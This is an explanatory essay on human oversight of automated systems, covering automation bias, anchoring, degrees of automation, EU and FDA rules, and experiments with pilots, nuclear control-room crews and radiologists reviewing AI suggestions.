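# Human oversight when the machine interprets the evidence

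## What oversight expects of the human reviewer

In human oversight, a person supervises an automated system and can correct or stop it. Pilots oversee autopilots, plant staff oversee control systems, and radiologists oversee software that reads scans. Regulators treat oversight as a safeguard against failures that engineers cannot design out, and the European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk.

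The human reviewer is expected to examine the evidence, decide what it means, compare her interpretation with what the machine has done or proposes to do, and step in if something is wrong. Many systems now interpret the evidence for her, producing a suggested diagnosis, a risk rating or a summary. Fluent AI (language models and the agents built on them) presents that interpretation in well-formed, confident prose. Whether she still checks anything or mostly approves what she is given depends on details that the word "oversight" tends to obscure.

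### A scan with and without a suggested finding

Suppose a radiologist in an emergency department is looking for bleeding in a CT scan of a patient's head. With only the scan, she scrolls through the slices, notices a bright patch near the skull and considers whether it is fresh blood, a harmless calcification or a scanner artefact. Now suppose software outlines the patch and displays a high probability of haemorrhage beside it. She still has all the original images, but she also has an answer, and part of her job is now to decide whether she agrees with it.

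*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes a case much like this one. A radiologist uses a tool that highlights and scores suspect regions, and a senior radiologist audits the results. In the paper's account, the first radiologist both uses the tool to reach a diagnosis and oversees it whenever she overrides a wrong output.

The scan is raw data, meaning evidence that has not yet been interpreted. The outline and the score are an interpretation, a claim about what the evidence means. The boundary is not perfectly sharp, because a scanner computes its image from X-ray measurements, and even an unlabeled outline suggests where to look. For most purposes it is enough to ask whether the reviewer could reach a different answer from the machine's based on what is on her screen.

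The boundary matters because a second opinion is worth most when it is independent. Suppose, for illustration, that the tool misses 10 of every 100 bleeds and that the radiologist working alone would also miss 10. If their misses are unrelated and either one can raise the alarm, together they miss about 1 in 100. If she simply defers to the tool, accepting whatever it shows without review, they miss 10 and she catches nothing the tool missed. Real pairs fall somewhere in between. Faint bleeds are hard for both people and software to detect, so even a radiologist who never saw the outline would share some of the tool's misses. Letting either one raise the alarm also produces more false alarms. Experiments with clinicians have found that seeing a tool's output does push them towards deference, but how far the outline pushes her is an empirical question.

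### How much of the work the machine does

*A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), by Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens, is the standard account of what a machine can take over. It divides a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A machine can do all or part of any stage, and a designer can set the level of automation for each stage separately.

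| Stage | Health-care example | What the reviewer can still do herself |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | A monitor alerts staff to a symptom | Work out what the symptom means |
| Analysing it | Software forms a diagnosis | Check the diagnosis against the symptoms and choose a treatment |
| Choosing an action | Software recommends a treatment | Check the treatment, and the diagnosis behind it |
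| Carrying it out | A pump delivers the drug | Watch for harm and stop the pump |

Within a stage, the level of automation ranges from slight to complete. For choosing an action, the paper's ten-step scale starts with a machine that offers no help. At higher levels, the machine lists the options, then narrows them to a few, then suggests one, then acts if the person approves, then acts unless the person objects in time. At the top, it acts alone and ignores the person. Researchers use "degree of automation" for the total work the machine does. The degree rises when the machine moves into later stages and when it does more within a stage.

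Every stage after data gathering depends on an interpretation of the evidence. A recommendation to operate, for example, presupposes a diagnosis. If the screen shows only the recommendation, the reviewer has to reconstruct the diagnosis before she can disagree with it. AI agents take this further, since a single program may gather the evidence, analyse it, choose an action, carry it out and then write the account of what it did. The reviewer receives a trace, which is the record of steps, reasons and summaries that the agent shows its user, and she may have no other view of the raw data.

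### The errors a reviewer can make

Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's output over contrary evidence. A radiologist shows this bias if she sees that a bright patch looks like calcification but reports a bleed because the tool outlined it.

*Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, defines two kinds of mistake that the bias leads to. A commission error is following incorrect advice, as when a doctor treats a healthy patient for a bleed that the tool wrongly reported. An omission error is failing to act because the tool gave no prompt, as when a radiologist misses a small second bleed that the tool didn't mark.

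Omission errors are harder for oversight to deal with, because a sceptical reviewer can test wrong advice but a missing alert gives her nothing to test. Recruitment software has this problem on a larger scale. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere et al., 2026) describes a hiring process in which AI extracts details from CVs, scores the applicants and produces a ranked shortlist, after which human recruiters make the final decision. A recruiter can question any name on the shortlist, but to find a good candidate whom the software scored too low, she would have to go back through the CVs, which is the work her employer bought the software to avoid.

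Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that automation bias is especially likely when a system works well, because a rational person then turns her attention to other tasks. It would therefore be unfair to blame it all on laziness. If the tool is wrong once in 200 scans, a radiologist who rechecks everything finds nothing 199 times for each error she catches. After enough uneventful weeks she rechecks less carefully, which Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey called "learned carelessness".

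Anchoring, by contrast, does not require trust. It is the pull of a first answer on later judgment, even when the person tries to judge afresh. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a judge who sees a score for a defendant's risk of reoffending alongside the case file. A high score makes a finding of high risk more likely, because the judge then selectively notices facts that fit it. In *Playing Dice With Criminal Sentences* (2006), Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack found that legal professionals who threw a high number on loaded dice went on to give longer sentences than those who threw a low one, even though nobody would trust dice to set a sentence. So a reviewer could distrust the software completely and still end up closer to its answer than she would have by herself, and it is not obvious that warning her about over-reliance would help.

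Situation awareness, a term from aviation research, means knowing the current state of the thing under supervision, what that state means and what is likely to happen next. A radiologist has it if she notices that the tool has flagged nothing from one scanner all morning, realises that the connection has failed, and foresees that urgent cases from that scanner will sit unread in the queue.

### What effective review requires

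Sterz and colleagues see reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight. From that purpose they derive four conditions, all of which the reviewer must meet.

Epistemic access is knowing enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong and which intervention would help. Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference, for example through a stop button on a factory robot or the right to disregard a score in university admissions. If the button malfunctions, or if people in the workplace ignore the reviewer's actions by default, she has only "pseudo-options". Self-control is the ability to decide on a course of action and follow it through. Someone watching a fleet of driverless vehicles, on a shift so dull that any normal person's mind would wander, lacks it through no fault of her own. Fitting intentions are those that suit the role, above all the wish to reduce risk. A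 malicious reviewer lacks them, and conflicting duties in a job description can also rule them out. For example, an HR manager who must both invite the best candidates and guard against unfair rankings may find that the two duties favour different candidates.

Sterz and colleagues adopt an account of responsibility in which a person with epistemic access, causal power and self-control is morally responsible for the outcome. For them, an effective reviewer is therefore one who is morally responsible and has fitting intentions. A hospital can name a radiologist as responsible for the tool's output, but on this account she is not morally responsible for it if the screen and the schedule leave her no real chance of spotting an error. Gaube and colleagues also worry that badly designed oversight gives people the responsibility for preventing harm without the agency to do it.

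A ready-made interpretation most directly affects the reviewer's epistemic access, and the same sentence on a screen can both improve and undermine it. Sterz and colleagues list explanations of a system's output among the things that improve the reviewer's knowledge, but they also warn that being influenced by the system's answer undermines it.

Gaube and colleagues divide this knowledge side of oversight into having the right information, detecting the relevant cues in it, and interpreting those cues correctly. For the head scan, the reviewer needs the complete set of slices as well as the outlined one, a valid confidence estimate, and a warning if the developers never tested the tool on this kind of patient. Detection means noticing the faint second bleed, which she may miss if the screen is cluttered or she looks for only ten seconds. Interpretation means telling blood from calcification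 and judging how much a mistake would matter for this patient.

A reviewer with raw data goes through these in order, but one with a suggested finding starts from an answer to the last one and has to work back to cues she might have picked up unprompted. The framework draws on signal detection theory, in which an observer accumulates evidence until there is enough to justify acting. On this view, a wrong suggestion could change which cues the radiologist takes in, or raise the amount of contrary evidence she wants before she overrides the tool. Better displays might help with the cues, but they would do much less for a radiologist who has seen the problem and doubts her right to object.

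That doubt can come from the workplace as much as from the software. Sterz and colleagues note that accountability may sharpen reviewers' attention, but that a reviewer who must file a report after every override, and fears she cannot justify it well, may let the output stand. The framework from Gaube and colleagues accordingly adds two requirements for stepping in. The reviewer must have the authority, skill and willingness to act, and a workable intervention must exist at the time.

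Sterz and colleagues don't specify how much knowledge and power a reviewer needs, arguing that this varies by setting. That is reasonable as philosophy, but it gives a hospital little to measure. Gaube and colleagues propose a definition that is easier to test, in which oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely or less severe. They describe three increasingly demanding ways to achieve this. The reviewer can take over when the system fails, she can catch its errors, or she and the system can together do better than either would alone. The third requires her to leave correct outputs alone as well as fix wrong ones. If all mistakes are equally serious, a reviewer who catches five errors but overturns ten correct answers has done worse than if she had accepted every output.

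### The same expectation in law

Since 2018, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation has given people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, decisions authorised by other laws, and explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the result. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. On that reasoning, Article 22 still applies when a bank employee signs whatever the score implies.

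Article 14 of the AI Act obliges providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, with the aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Its fourth paragraph requires the provider to enable a reviewer, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand the system's capacities and limitations well enough to monitor it and deal with anomalies. The reviewer must also be able to interpret the output correctly and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely or over-rely on that output automatically. Finally, the reviewer must be able to decide not to use the system in a particular situation, to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

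The Act's list fits the four conditions fairly well, as Sterz and colleagues show. Understanding the system and interpreting its output fall under epistemic access. Overriding and stopping the system fall under causal power and self-control, and awareness of over-reliance falls under epistemic access and self-control. The fourth condition, fitting intentions, has little direct equivalent in the list, since the Act regulates what people do more than why they do it.

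They also find a gap in Article 14(4), which covers the correct interpretation of the system's output but does not mention its input. A radiologist could satisfy that point by understanding what a 90 per cent probability score means, without looking at the scan. They think the point about automation bias is out of place too, because it singles out one psychological effect when exhaustion, low motivation and other biases also matter. That point only requires providers to enable the reviewer "to remain aware" of the tendency, and awareness does not necessarily remove it.

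These requirements are not yet binding. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law of 8 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems because technical standards and national enforcement arrangements were running late. Article 14 now applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates. Systems on the market before the relevant date generally come under the rules only if their designs change significantly afterwards, but those for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

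For a time, it was unclear whether the AI Act's human oversight requirement would apply to the radiologist's tool. EU medical device law has no such requirement of its own, according to Hogan Lovells' *The concept of human oversight over AI in medical devices*, and in December 2025 the Commission proposed taking most AI medical devices out of the AI Act's scope. Parliament and Council left that proposal out of their May 2026 agreement, so the law firm expected both sets of rules to continue to apply.

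In the United States, the same expectation is a condition for exemption from medical device regulation. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that supports clinical decisions is not a medical device if it meets four criteria. It must not analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests or patterns from sensors. It must work with medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines. It must support or provide recommendations to a health professional. Its purpose must be to let that professional "independently review the basis" of a recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on it when she decides about an individual patient.

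In its latest guidance, a nonbinding document issued on 29 January 2026, the FDA explained what it considers independent review to involve. The maker should state who the software is for, which patients it covers and what information it needs, and should describe in plain language how the algorithm works, what data it is based on and how it performed in clinical studies. The output should show the patient information relevant to the recommendation, including anything missing or corrupt. In one of the agency's examples, software lists treatment options for end-stage kidney disease, shows how the patient's details match the criteria in the practice guidelines and indicates whether any expected information was absent from the record. Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the independent-review criterion because the professional is unlikely to have time for a review. The FDA adds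 that automation bias increases when a situation requires urgent action.

The head-scan tool therefore fails on two counts, because it analyses an image and because a brain bleed needs urgent treatment. In radiology, the FDA draws its line almost exactly between raw data and interpretation. It does not intend to enforce device rules against software that drafts a summary with a diagnostic recommendation from a radiologist's findings, for her to revise, if the software meets the other criteria. If the same software analyses the image to produce the findings, it is a device.

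The exemption depends on independent review, yet it is open only to software whose inputs a person or another machine has largely interpreted already. The FDA's examples of ordinary medical information include a summary of the output of legally marketed image-reading software, such as a note that the software made twelve annotations. A clinician could therefore review the whole stated basis of a recommendation without ever checking another program's reading of the scan.

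The criterion also depends on what the software is for. A developer meets it by designing the product to enable independent review and supplying the information reviewers need. The FDA notes that developers may sometimes need usability testing to find out whether they have succeeded. Otherwise, the guidance does not call for evidence that clinicians who receive the information use it.

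## Cockpit and control-room experiments on displays that inform and displays that advise

Long before regulators wrote guidance on independent review, researchers in aviation and process control were testing whether people use the information on a display or simply follow its conclusion. They distinguish status displays, which show what is happening, from command displays, which show what to do about it.

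Aircraft icing illustrates the difference between status and command displays. Ice on the wings can cause a stall, and the usual recovery is to lower the nose and add power. Ice on the tailplane can pitch the nose down suddenly, and the recovery is nearly the opposite: pulling back and raising the flaps. A status display would show that ice is affecting the tail, and the pilot would choose how to respond. A command display would show the response itself, so the pilot could follow it without knowing where the ice was.

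Both displays show interpreted data. *Smart icing systems for aircraft icing safety* reports that icing sensors of the time mainly detected ice building up, and that pilots had no processed information about how the ice was affecting the aircraft's performance. To provide that information, Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002) describe a system that uses the whole aircraft as an ice sensor, measuring changes in performance and control during flight and inferring the effect of ice from them. Even a status display built on such a system would therefore show the pilot an inference.

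### Wrong advice in simulated ice

Nadine Sarter, one of the researchers on the icing project, and Beth Schroeder tested both kinds of display in 2001. Twenty-seven pilots, in three groups of nine, flew 20 simulated approaches with icing. One group had no aid, another had a status display and the third had a command display. Within each group, the experimenters varied whether the aid was accurate, how familiar the icing condition was, when the ice appeared and whether the autopilot was on.

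Pilots with either display handled the ice better than pilots without one when the aid was accurate, but worse when it was wrong. Wrong information hurt performance most with command displays and in unfamiliar icing conditions. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work, including medicine and process control, unless the aid is perfectly reliable.

The most telling result is that pilots with a faulty display did worse than pilots with no display. Both groups could feel how the aircraft was handling, but those with the faulty display made less use of what they felt. A wrong command is also plausibly harder to catch than a wrong status, since a pilot can compare "ice on the tail" directly with the aircraft's behaviour but has little to compare a command with in an unfamiliar condition. However, each pilot used only one type of display, and the comparison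 between displays included only nine pilots for each type.

The demand for perfect reliability also seems stricter than necessary. Suppose a command display gains *g* over a status display each time it is right and loses *l* each time it is wrong. It is then better on average whenever its error rate is below *g*/(*g* + *l*). If a wrong command loses 19 times what a right one gains, the threshold is 5 per cent. The tolerable error rate depends on the stakes, and could be far lower in a cockpit, where the loss may be the aircraft.

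Two earlier experiments had similar results. In *Status or Recommendation* (1990), William Crocoll and Bruce Coury used a simulated air-defence task in which people identified aircraft and decided whether to engage them. An aid that sometimes misclassified targets gave people either status information or a recommended identification. Its mistakes did more harm when it gave recommendations.

Charles Layton, Philip Smith and Elaine McCoy (1994) asked airline pilots to replan flights around bad weather. In the least automated version of their planning tool, pilots sketched routes and the computer worked out the consequences. In the most automated version, the computer proposed a route at the start. When the proposed route was poor, pilots who saw it were more likely to choose it than pilots who had to sketch their own. This looks more like anchoring than obedience, because the pilots saw the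 suggestion before they had looked for alternatives, and it may have influenced which ones they considered.

### Eighteen experiments, ranked

Other experiments gave mixed results. Some found that automation improved normal performance and worsened performance when it failed, some found no such trade-off, and a few suggested that a medium level of automation was best. In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues combined 18 experiments that had each compared at least two degrees of automation. They were testing what researchers call the lumberjack effect, which Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), sum up as "the higher the trees are, the harder they fall". (DOA stands for degree of automation.)

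The experiments measured different things, from decision accuracy to the time needed to find a fault, so the team used rankings. Within each experiment, the unaided condition got rank 0, and each step up in automation got the next rank. This method cannot rank a lot of automation at an early stage against a little at a late one, but none of the 18 experiments required that comparison.

The team then ranked the same conditions by outcome, counting only statistically significant differences. If one of three conditions did significantly better than the others, it got rank 3 and the other two each got rank 1.5.

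Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree. Take every possible pair of conditions. A pair agrees if the more automated condition also ranks higher on the outcome, and disagrees if it ranks lower. With no ties:

tau = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / all pairs

A tau of 1 means the outcome always rises with automation, −1 means it always falls, and 0 means there is no consistent direction. The last column below translates the averages, assuming for simplicity that there were no ties.

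| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau | Pairs in which the more automated condition ranks higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | .509 | About 75 in 100 |
| Performance after a breakdown | 9 | −.337 | About 33 in 100 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −.294 | About 35 in 100 |
| Subjective workload | 12 | −.242 | About 38 in 100 |

The benefit in normal operation was therefore fairly dependable, while the drawbacks were weaker tendencies with many exceptions. Situation awareness fell with automation in five experiments, showed no relation to it in four and rose in two.

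None of these figures shows how large the differences were. An experiment with two conditions can score only 1, 0 or −1. Saving a second and saving a minute both score 1 if they are significant, and a large difference scores 0 if the experiment was too small to confirm it.

The significance tests were also one-tailed, so they tested only for a change in the predicted direction. They gave p-values of .031 for performance after a breakdown and .049 for situation awareness. Testing for a change in either direction would roughly double these to .06 and .10, above the usual threshold of .05. The p-value for the routine benefit, .0005, would still be well below the threshold.

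"Breakdown" here covers only cases in which the automation stopped altogether and people had to do the task by hand. Sarter and Schroeder's experiment contributes only to the routine row, where it scores 1, and the breakdown figure does not include the harm from their faulty displays. Wrong advice could count in the situation awareness row, because the team treated commission and omission errors as signs of lost awareness.

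This limits what we can infer about human review from the breakdown result. Gaube and colleagues distinguish between taking over from a failed system and detecting its errors, and the breakdown figure concerns the first. A person whose screen goes blank knows that she has lost her aid, but a reviewer shown a wrong interpretation gets no such signal.

### When a diagnosis is the decision

In a follow-up analysis, the team picked out six experiments that compared automation for gathering or analysing information with automation for choosing or carrying out an action. The average tau in these experiments rose to .68 for routine performance and fell to −.90 for performance after a breakdown. The team concluded that people become much more vulnerable when a machine starts choosing actions for them. They advised that people keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions where taking over by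 hand matters.

The results suggest that people cope better with an automated assessment as long as they still decide what to do. This is evidence against the simple claim that machine interpretation itself causes the harm, because in that case most of the harm should appear as soon as the machine begins to analyse the evidence. Sarter and Schroeder's findings are partly consistent with this. Their pilots did better with a wrong status display than with a wrong command display, but worse than with no display.

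The evidence for the figure of −.90 is limited. Only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, with taus of −.816 and −1. Both experiments came from a group that included Onnasch and her co-author Dietrich Manzey. The team also chose this comparison after seeing the main results, so the finding is better treated as a promising hypothesis than a measured threshold.

The four-stage model is also difficult to apply to human review. It treats a diagnosis as part of analysis and a treatment as part of choosing an action. That suits an emergency doctor who sees the word "haemorrhage" on a screen, since she still has to decide whether to call a surgeon. It suits a radiologist less well, because her decision is the diagnosis itself, and the same word on the screen gives her nearly all of it.

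In Crocoll and Coury's experiment, too, the recommendation was a statement about what the evidence meant, since it identified the target. It counted as a recommendation because the participants' task was to identify the target.

Onnasch and her colleagues' explanation also suggests that the task matters more than the label. They appealed to the generation effect, a finding from memory research that people remember material better when they produce it themselves than when they only read it. On this view, choosing an action would keep a person aware of the system's state. If so, the critical boundary should lie wherever the reviewer stops producing the answer her job requires. For a pilot, it might lie between knowing where the ice is and choosing how to fly, and for a radiologist, between seeing a bright patch and calling it blood. This remains an inference, because the meta-analysis did not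 compare people who had the same display but different tasks. A direct test would give two groups the same diagnostic display, ask one for a diagnosis and the other for a treatment, and compare how many of the display's errors each group missed.

### Nuclear crews and a stuck valve

Greg Jamieson of the University of Toronto and Gyrd Skraaning of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology doubt that the lumberjack effect holds outside the laboratory. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), they pointed out that only four of the 18 experiments had used anyone other than students. In one of the four, routine performance got worse as automation increased. Two showed no relation between automation and any of the measures. The fourth, by Sarter and Schroeder, supported the model, but only for routine performance. Jamieson and Skraaning accepted that the model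 might make useful predictions for simple work, but saw little evidence that it did so for complex work.

The results without effects are weaker evidence than they seem. One of those two experiments, on controlling several drones, had only three participants in each automation condition, and the ranking method counts any difference that isn't statistically significant as a tie. We can conclude little about experts from the absence of an effect in such a small sample.

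Jamieson and Skraaning's objection to the ranking itself is harder to dismiss. They cite a US aviation working group, which found that several airlines had written policies around a simple ladder of automation levels and then abandoned it. Pilots switch the autopilot, autothrottle and flight management system on and off in different combinations, and those combinations cannot be ranked on a single ladder.

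In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) also describe the nuclear power simulator experiments that led to their own disillusionment. In a 2009 experiment, automation took a simulated plant from cold start-up to half power, and operators stepped in when systems failed. The researchers found 17 cases in the records where operators had probably lost track of events. After experts examined these cases, the researchers concluded that the expected decline in performance had not occurred. In an earlier experiment at a French simulator, automated procedures made routine work more efficient but had no effect on situation awareness, workload or performance during failures. Most participants in the French experiment were engineers working alone, not licensed crews.

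*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020; first published online in 2019) reports the main test. Eight licensed crews worked in a full-scale simulation of a nuclear control room. The experiment compared manual work with three degrees of automation in a computerised system that helped crews carry out procedures. Each scenario began with about half an hour of testing the pressure relief system, in which the crew opened and closed 16 pilot valves. One pilot valve failed and left a relief valve stuck open, and the crew was supposed to isolate it by closing a block valve. A further disturbance, followed by an automatic reactor shutdown, made the same fault relevant again.

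Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, contrary to the model's prediction. The researchers found none of the predicted effects on workload or on how well crews dealt with the failure. They advised designers to be cautious about applying the model to complex work.

Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test. Their most important objection was that the valve had failed but the procedure system had not. In a fair test, the system would have disappeared, suggested a wrong step or left out a critical fact about the plant. They thought it quite plausible that an aid that helps with faults would improve a crew's response to a fault if the aid itself kept working.

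To measure situation awareness, the researchers asked operators after each scenario to rate how important various plant parameters had been, then scored how closely the ratings matched those of experts. Wickens and colleagues also criticised this measure, arguing that an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. That seems right, and it makes the ratings poor evidence of what crews knew while the scenario was unfolding, though they may show that crews understood it by the end.

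Two further objections were that the experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between normal running and failure, and that eight crews might be too few to reveal a real decline. Jamieson and Skraaning have the stronger argument on sample size. *The Harder They Fall* (2020) reported adding data from two more scenarios in the same series, which gave the analysis high statistical power. The effects on response time and task performance were still far from significant (p = .78 and p = .70).

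The crews' own ratings are harder for Jamieson and Skraaning to explain. As automation increased, operators reported more difficulty from being out of the loop, meaning that they had lost touch with what the system was doing. Wickens and colleagues wanted these ratings to carry more weight, since they bear directly on the point in dispute. Jamieson and Skraaning have answered that the ratings might reflect unfamiliar technology or a dislike of automation. Either is possible, and since the crews' measured performance did not decline, the ratings are better read as a warning than as proof of harm.

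### What should count as a failure

The two sides never quite agreed on what automation failure means. In *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (2021), Wickens wrote that automation helps when it is correct and hurts when it fails, which would make wrong advice a failure as well as a total breakdown. Skraaning and Jamieson argued in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) that researchers define the term either too narrowly or too broadly, and used aviation accidents to show what a narrow definition leaves out.

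One of their examples was Turkish Airlines Flight 1951, which crashed near Amsterdam in 2009. A faulty radio altimeter gave a false height, and the autothrottle reduced power as it was designed to do just before touchdown. The autothrottle itself was working correctly, but from the pilots' point of view the automation had failed. By that standard, the stuck valve was a realistic test. It even stopped the automated procedure, because the plant was not in the state the next step required.

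Wickens and colleagues' distinction still matters for human review, though. The nuclear crews had to notice a fault in the plant with help from a working system, and they never had to notice that the system itself had misread the plant, such as by reporting an open valve as closed. Their results are good evidence that more automation need not weaken experts' response to plant faults, but they do not show whether the crews would have caught a wrong interpretation.

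Sarter and Schroeder's experiment comes closer to that question. Jamieson and Skraaning's own table lists it as using commercial pilots, a full-scope simulator and complex scenarios. The pilots' professional skill did not protect them when the display was wrong. One experiment with 27 pilots cannot settle how experts in general respond, but it makes it hard to argue that wrong advice does harm only when students perform artificial tasks.

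Instead of removing the advice, designers can show more of what the automation is doing. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019) tested this in a series of experiments reported in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*. Making the automation visible brought the expected benefits when the automation controlled individual plant components. A third experiment failed to repeat those findings with automation that took over the steps of a procedure, and Skraaning and Jamieson warned designers not to assume that the principle extends to automation that acts as an agent. This may be because an operator can check a display about a single controller against a few instrument readings, but has to check many linked steps at once when the display covers a whole procedure.

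## How a displayed finding changes what clinicians see

Clinicians are easier to study than pilots or plant crews in one respect, because researchers can show them the same image with and without a machine's finding, then check both answers against a biopsy or a later diagnosis.

Suppose the outline around the bright patch appears as soon as the radiologist opens the head scan. She now starts from the software's answer, that the patch is blood. She looks for features that fit this answer, spends more time inside the outline than outside it, and stops once the patch looks enough like blood. Each step makes her more likely to agree with the software.

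The evidence for this account is uneven. Researchers have directly measured how a starting answer influences judgment, and they have some eye-tracking data on attention. But they have mostly inferred from clinicians' final answers that clinicians look for confirming signs and stop searching early.

### The pull of a first answer

Anchoring is easiest to measure when the answer is a number. Aubreville (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, reports an experiment in which 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, once alone and once with an AI estimate. The analysis treated the assisted answer as a weighted average:

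assisted estimate = (1 − *w*) × own estimate + *w* × AI estimate

If a pathologist would estimate 40 per cent on her own but settles on 46 after the AI shows 60, the weight she gives the AI's number, *w*, is 0.3. The experts gave the AI's number a significant positive weight, which rose under time pressure. Those with more experience or more confidence in their own ability relied on it less.

A positive weight can be reasonable, because the average of two independent estimates is often better than either, and the AI did improve the experts' performance overall. The weight does harm when it stays high for wrong answers. Greater weight under time pressure is more worrying, since a deadline doesn't make the AI more accurate, although hurried experts may also have had worse estimates of their own.

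*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. Their accuracy fell by a similar amount under both labels. Having an answer in front of them seems to have mattered more than its source.

The best evidence that a first answer sets off a search for confirming signs comes from outside medicine. In 2000, Mussweiler and Strack, two of the researchers behind the loaded-dice experiment, asked people in Germany whether the average car cost more or less than a given price. People given a high price were then quicker to recognise the names of expensive makes, and people given a low price were quicker to recognise cheap ones. Considering the price had brought matching facts to mind. A radiologist considering a suggested "haemorrhage"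 may likewise think of the features of fresh blood more readily than those of calcification. To test this in a clinic, researchers would have to measure how much weight she gives to features that support the suggestion and to those that contradict it. The clinical experiments described here recorded only answers and, in two cases, eye movements.

### Where radiologists look

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of ten readers from England's breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers interpreted 60 mammograms without AI, then the same 60 with AI six weeks later. The researchers deliberately included many of the software's mistakes in the set. The software had missed 14 of the 40 cancers and raised a false alarm on 14 of the 20 mammograms without cancer.

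On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71 per cent unaided to 39 per cent with the AI. Their eyes also paused slightly less often, 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that the researchers saw changes in visual search only where the AI was wrong and attributed the missed cancers to reduced search effort.

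That explanation goes somewhat beyond the data. The rate of fixations fell by about 6 per cent, while the readers' detections fell by almost half. A radiologist can miss a cancer because she never looks at it, because she glances at it without recognising it, or because she examines it and dismisses it. A fixation rate can't distinguish between these. If radiologists often dismiss cancers they have examined, telling them to search the whole image would not help much, because they have already looked in the right place.

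Another problem is that everyone read without AI first, so anything that made readers more reluctant to raise an alarm in the second round would look like an effect of the software. The results on false alarms are consistent with this. Readers correctly cleared 39 per cent of the images that the software had falsely marked when they used the AI and only 21 per cent without it, whereas automation bias should have led them to follow the false marks.

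The scores beside the marks may also explain that improvement. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, shows a normal mammogram that the software marked in three places, with suspicion scores of 35, 35 and 10 per cent. Six of the ten readers flagged something on it unaided, but only two did with the AI. The researchers counted the marks as false alarms, but a radiologist could reasonably have taken such low scores as reassurance.

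In a more favourable eye-tracking experiment by Jessie Gommers and colleagues, 12 radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had breast cancer. With AI support, they distinguished cancers from healthy cases more accurately and spent more time looking at regions with real lesions, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025). The two experiments are compatible, because if marks draw the eye, they should help when they are in the right place and may do harm when they are missing.

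It is harder to show that readers stop early. Taib's readers spent a median of 25 seconds on images with no marks and 34 seconds on those with four or more, but images with many marks also give a reader more to examine. Gommers and her colleagues found no evidence of an overall difference in reading time, though they suggested that low scores helped radiologists move faster through clearly normal cases. This saves time if the score is right, but it could also lead a radiologist to miss a cancer that the software has scored too low.

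### Twelve wrong suggestions in forty

In the best-known experiment on wrong suggestions, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (*Automation Bias in Mammography*, 2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that grades findings by how likely they are to be cancer and guides what happens to the patient next. Each mammogram came with a suggested category. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen them. The first ten were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

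| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did about equally well when the suggestion was right, so experience mattered mainly when the suggestion was wrong. Even the very experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time in those cases. Inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow suggestions that made a finding look more serious than it was. They averaged 4.0 on the study's measure of this bias, compared with 2.4 for the moderately experienced and 1.2 for the very experienced.

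Dratsch and colleagues compared right suggestions with wrong ones, rather than assisted reading with unassisted reading. The gap of 60 percentage points in the table therefore combines the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. If the inexperienced radiologists would have rated 60 per cent of the mammograms correctly by themselves, right suggestions raised their score by about 20 points and wrong ones lowered it by about 40. A different unaided score would change the split. The right and wrong suggestions also came with different mammograms, which may not have been equally difficult.

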